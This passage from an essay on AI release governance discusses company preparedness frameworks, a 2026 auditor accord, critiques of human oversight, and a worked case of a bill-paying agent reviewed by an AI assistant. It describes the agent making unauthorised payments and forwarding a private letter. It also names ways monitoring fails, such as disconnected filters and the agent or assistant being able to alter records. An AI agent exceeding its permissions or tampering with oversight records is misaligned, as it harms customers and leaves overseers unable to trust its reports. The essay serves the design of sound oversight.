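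OpenAI separates advice from decision. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a person they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was vaguer, leaving approval of the safety case to the "appropriate corporate governance function".

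OpenAI's arrangement makes it clear whom to ask, and written advice from a separate group lets the board see when the chief executive has overruled that group. But the chief executive is also responsible for the company's commercial success, so the protection depends on directors learning of a disagreement in time and being willing to act. According to its policy's change log, Anthropic has strengthened other checks by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers and by letting employees ask informally whether something might violate the policy. Informal questions are useful because an employee may notice a problem long before being certain enough to make an accusation.

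### The auditors six companies agreed to hire

On 29 September 2026, the heads of several AI companies signed an accord with US President Donald Trump. Under the accord, each company should have controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, and an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An independent board committee should receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and wanted the companies to police themselves.

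In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They would also "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

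The order of these steps is a problem. An auditor who starts on 1 January may have no agreed minimum standards to test against for a month, and the board committee could hold its first review before the auditor has found anything. The accord, as Mascellino describes it, also doesn't give the auditor a say over releases. The auditor could still be useful, because they might find failures like the disconnected filters at Anthropic, which went unnoticed for eleven months.

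The value of auditors will depend largely on what they can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires auditors to see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

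The companies will also choose and pay their auditors, as in financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit, and a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from a larger market for audits, but the recommendations would also restrict them. None of these protections was among the commitments with December and January deadlines.

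The paper suggests that auditors might receive an AI-written summary of information that is too sensitive to share. This would protect trade secrets, but the auditors would then depend on an assistant whose errors they cannot check. If the summary is the only option, someone independent should compare it with a sample of the originals on the company's premises.

A government could act as a further check, but Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House's vetting of new models was voluntary for companies and that the White House did not plan to publish the framework it would use. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model had to do to pass.

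### When a person only appears to decide

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what they expect, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. The policies then do harm, because officials can justify a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. Green would instead require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before it adopts an algorithm.

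In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest person can take the blame, even if they had little control over it, while the system's reputation survives. One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator light showed the operators that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was still open. A safety reviewer would be in much the same position if the log they were watching was empty because the filter had been disconnected.

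Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that by the time an official reviews a result, designers have already chosen the goals, the data and the trade-offs. Santoro calls it an "oversight fallacy" to hold people accountable for visible results when the real choices are made during design. In Santoro's invented example, a city lets software coordinate its services. The software sends more police to areas with more recorded crime, the extra police record more crime, and no single decision looks wrong.

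In the bill-paying case, before the executive reads the 12 confirmed payments, engineers have decided what to test and someone has decided what counts as permission. If nobody had thought of shared accounts, the executive could have read every transcript carefully and still missed the danger. Santoro would set limits beforehand, covering what the system may pursue, which data it may use, when it may act alone and what should make it pause.

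These criticisms are strongest against the review of individual outputs, where one person approves hundreds of items a day. A release decision is rarer and slower, and the person making it can ask for more tests. This only partly answers Green, because it shows only that good oversight is possible. Developers still need evidence that their own reviewers provide it. If reviewers fail to catch planted errors, a developer shouldn't list human review among its safeguards.

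The reply to Elish is to give responsibility to the person who has control. The analyst who cleared one session can't change the release date, hire more reviewers or replace the evaluator. An executive can do all three and should answer for the result, including for the analyst having only 96 seconds per transcript. An analyst who ignored clear evidence is still at fault for that mistake, but not for the release.

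Santoro is right that people should set limits before they see test results, because those limits are harder to bend. But the people who set them can't foresee everything. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what it found in tests, although its framework didn't require it to. A developer needs written limits that executives can't quietly relax, and it also needs an executive with the authority to refuse a release that meets them all.

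Santoro also separates administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, such as a trade-off that nobody with authority approved. An executive can let engineers correct the evaluator's error rates but still has to defend the choice to accept some leaks of private letters in exchange for a more convenient agent.

### What a real decision requires

Manheim and Homewood use "control" for the power to prevent a failure, and "oversight" mainly for governance and for finding and correcting failures afterwards. Oversight can prevent harm only if someone also has control. They warn that a person who merely approves what an automated process has already decided adds a "veneer" of oversight. They want a company to argue specifically why its arrangement works. For a release decision, that argument should cover five things.

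The accountable executive needs time to decide, so the decision date must be movable. If a review has to end on Thursday because the launch is on Friday, approval is the only convenient answer. The executive should have the complete evidence several days before the decision, and those days should start over if the agent changes late in the review.

The accountable person also needs to read some of the raw evidence. A summary can help them find the important transcripts, but they should also read a few that neither the assistant nor the staff picked out. In the bill-paying case, the executive could read the 12 confirmed payments, the session with the medical letter, 10 of the 48 flags that staff dismissed and 20 random unflagged sessions. Reading these 43 transcripts would take about three and a half hours. It would show the executive what words such as "unauthorised" mean in practice and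 help them ask better questions. The sample is too small to measure the assistant's errors, so the validation is still needed for that.

Manheim and Homewood argue that a supervisor must understand a system's inputs and outputs, how its parts interact and how it responds to change. This does not have to mean expertise in machine learning. A practical test is whether the executive can explain the main conclusion to a sceptical colleague without notes. An executive is not ready to decide if they can't explain why the best estimate is 15 unauthorised payments when staff found only 12. An adviser who doesn't report to the product team can help with technical questions, as long as the executive understands the answers.

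The power to refuse has to exist in practice as well as on paper. The executive should be able to delay the release without anyone's permission and shouldn't earn a bonus for meeting the launch date. Past refusals are the best evidence that this power exists. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April and delayed another model in November, so its leaders have shown they can refuse. It is less clear whether a safety officer at any developer could refuse a release that the chief executive wanted.

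Finally, the person needs to leave a record, written at the time. For the bill-paying agent, it might contain these entries:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What did the assistant do? | It read 20,000 sessions, flagged 60 and helped to draft the report. A second model criticised the draft. |
| How reliable is it? | It caught 80 percent of planted unauthorised payments. Nobody has measured how well it detects privacy breaches. |
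| What did the executive examine? | 43 transcripts, the comparison with the bank's records and every written objection. |
| Where did the executive disagree with it? | It rated the forwarded letter as minor because the former husband was a joint account holder. The executive considered it serious. |
| Who else disagreed? | One engineer wanted two more weeks of tests with shared accounts. |
| What remains unknown? | How often the agent discloses private information in ways that nobody tested. |

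If the entry on disagreement is empty for release after release, the assistant may be excellent, or the executive may have stopped thinking independently. The board can find out which by asking someone else to decide an old case from the same evidence. The record should also list the occasions when the assistant changed the executive's mind, since these show how much influence it had.

An honest record is worth keeping even if lawyers object. It might help the company's opponents in court, especially if it shows that the executive knew about a danger and accepted it, but a company without a record would struggle to show that it had been careful. The auditors of listed American companies have to keep their working papers for seven years despite the same risk. The board committee and the outside auditor should receive the full version, and the public should receive a shorter one without customers'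 details.

### When to stop relying on the assistant

The executive's approval of the bill-paying agent depends on a forecast of how many unauthorised payments it will make. Of the 12 confirmed payments, three were for 50 dollars or less and would get past the new check. Allowing for payments the assistant missed, the rate is about 3.75 in 20,000 sessions. If each of the 5,000 customers uses the agent 20 times a month, the company should expect about 19 small unauthorised payments a month.

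If the forecast is right, 30 or more such payments would occur in only about one month in a hundred. The company should therefore suspend automatic payments if it confirms 30 in a month, and suspend the agent altogether if it sends even one private document to the wrong person. Because customers may not notice small payments, staff also have to check a random sample against what customers approved. The engineer on duty should be able to suspend the agent without asking anyone, but only the executive should be able to restart it.

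Other events would cast doubt on the assistant itself. The company should stop relying on its results if any of these occurs:

- The assistant's validation has expired, for example because someone changed its version or trained the agent on its grades.
- The assistant misses 17 or more of 50 new planted cases. If it still caught 80 percent, it would do this badly only about 1.4 percent of the time.
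- The transcripts and the bank's records disagree, and staff can't explain the difference.
- A person finds serious harm in a session that the assistant had passed.
- Staff discover that the agent or the assistant could have altered the records.

When one of these happens, the company first has to work out which of its conclusions depended on the assistant. It doesn't automatically have to take the agent offline. The check on large payments works whether or not the assistant reads transcripts well, and the bank's records still show what the agent paid. But the estimate of 19 small payments a month would no longer be reliable, so staff would have to read a random sample of sessions themselves to replace it. If they can't do that by a deadline the executive set in advance, the company should withdraw the agent until they can.
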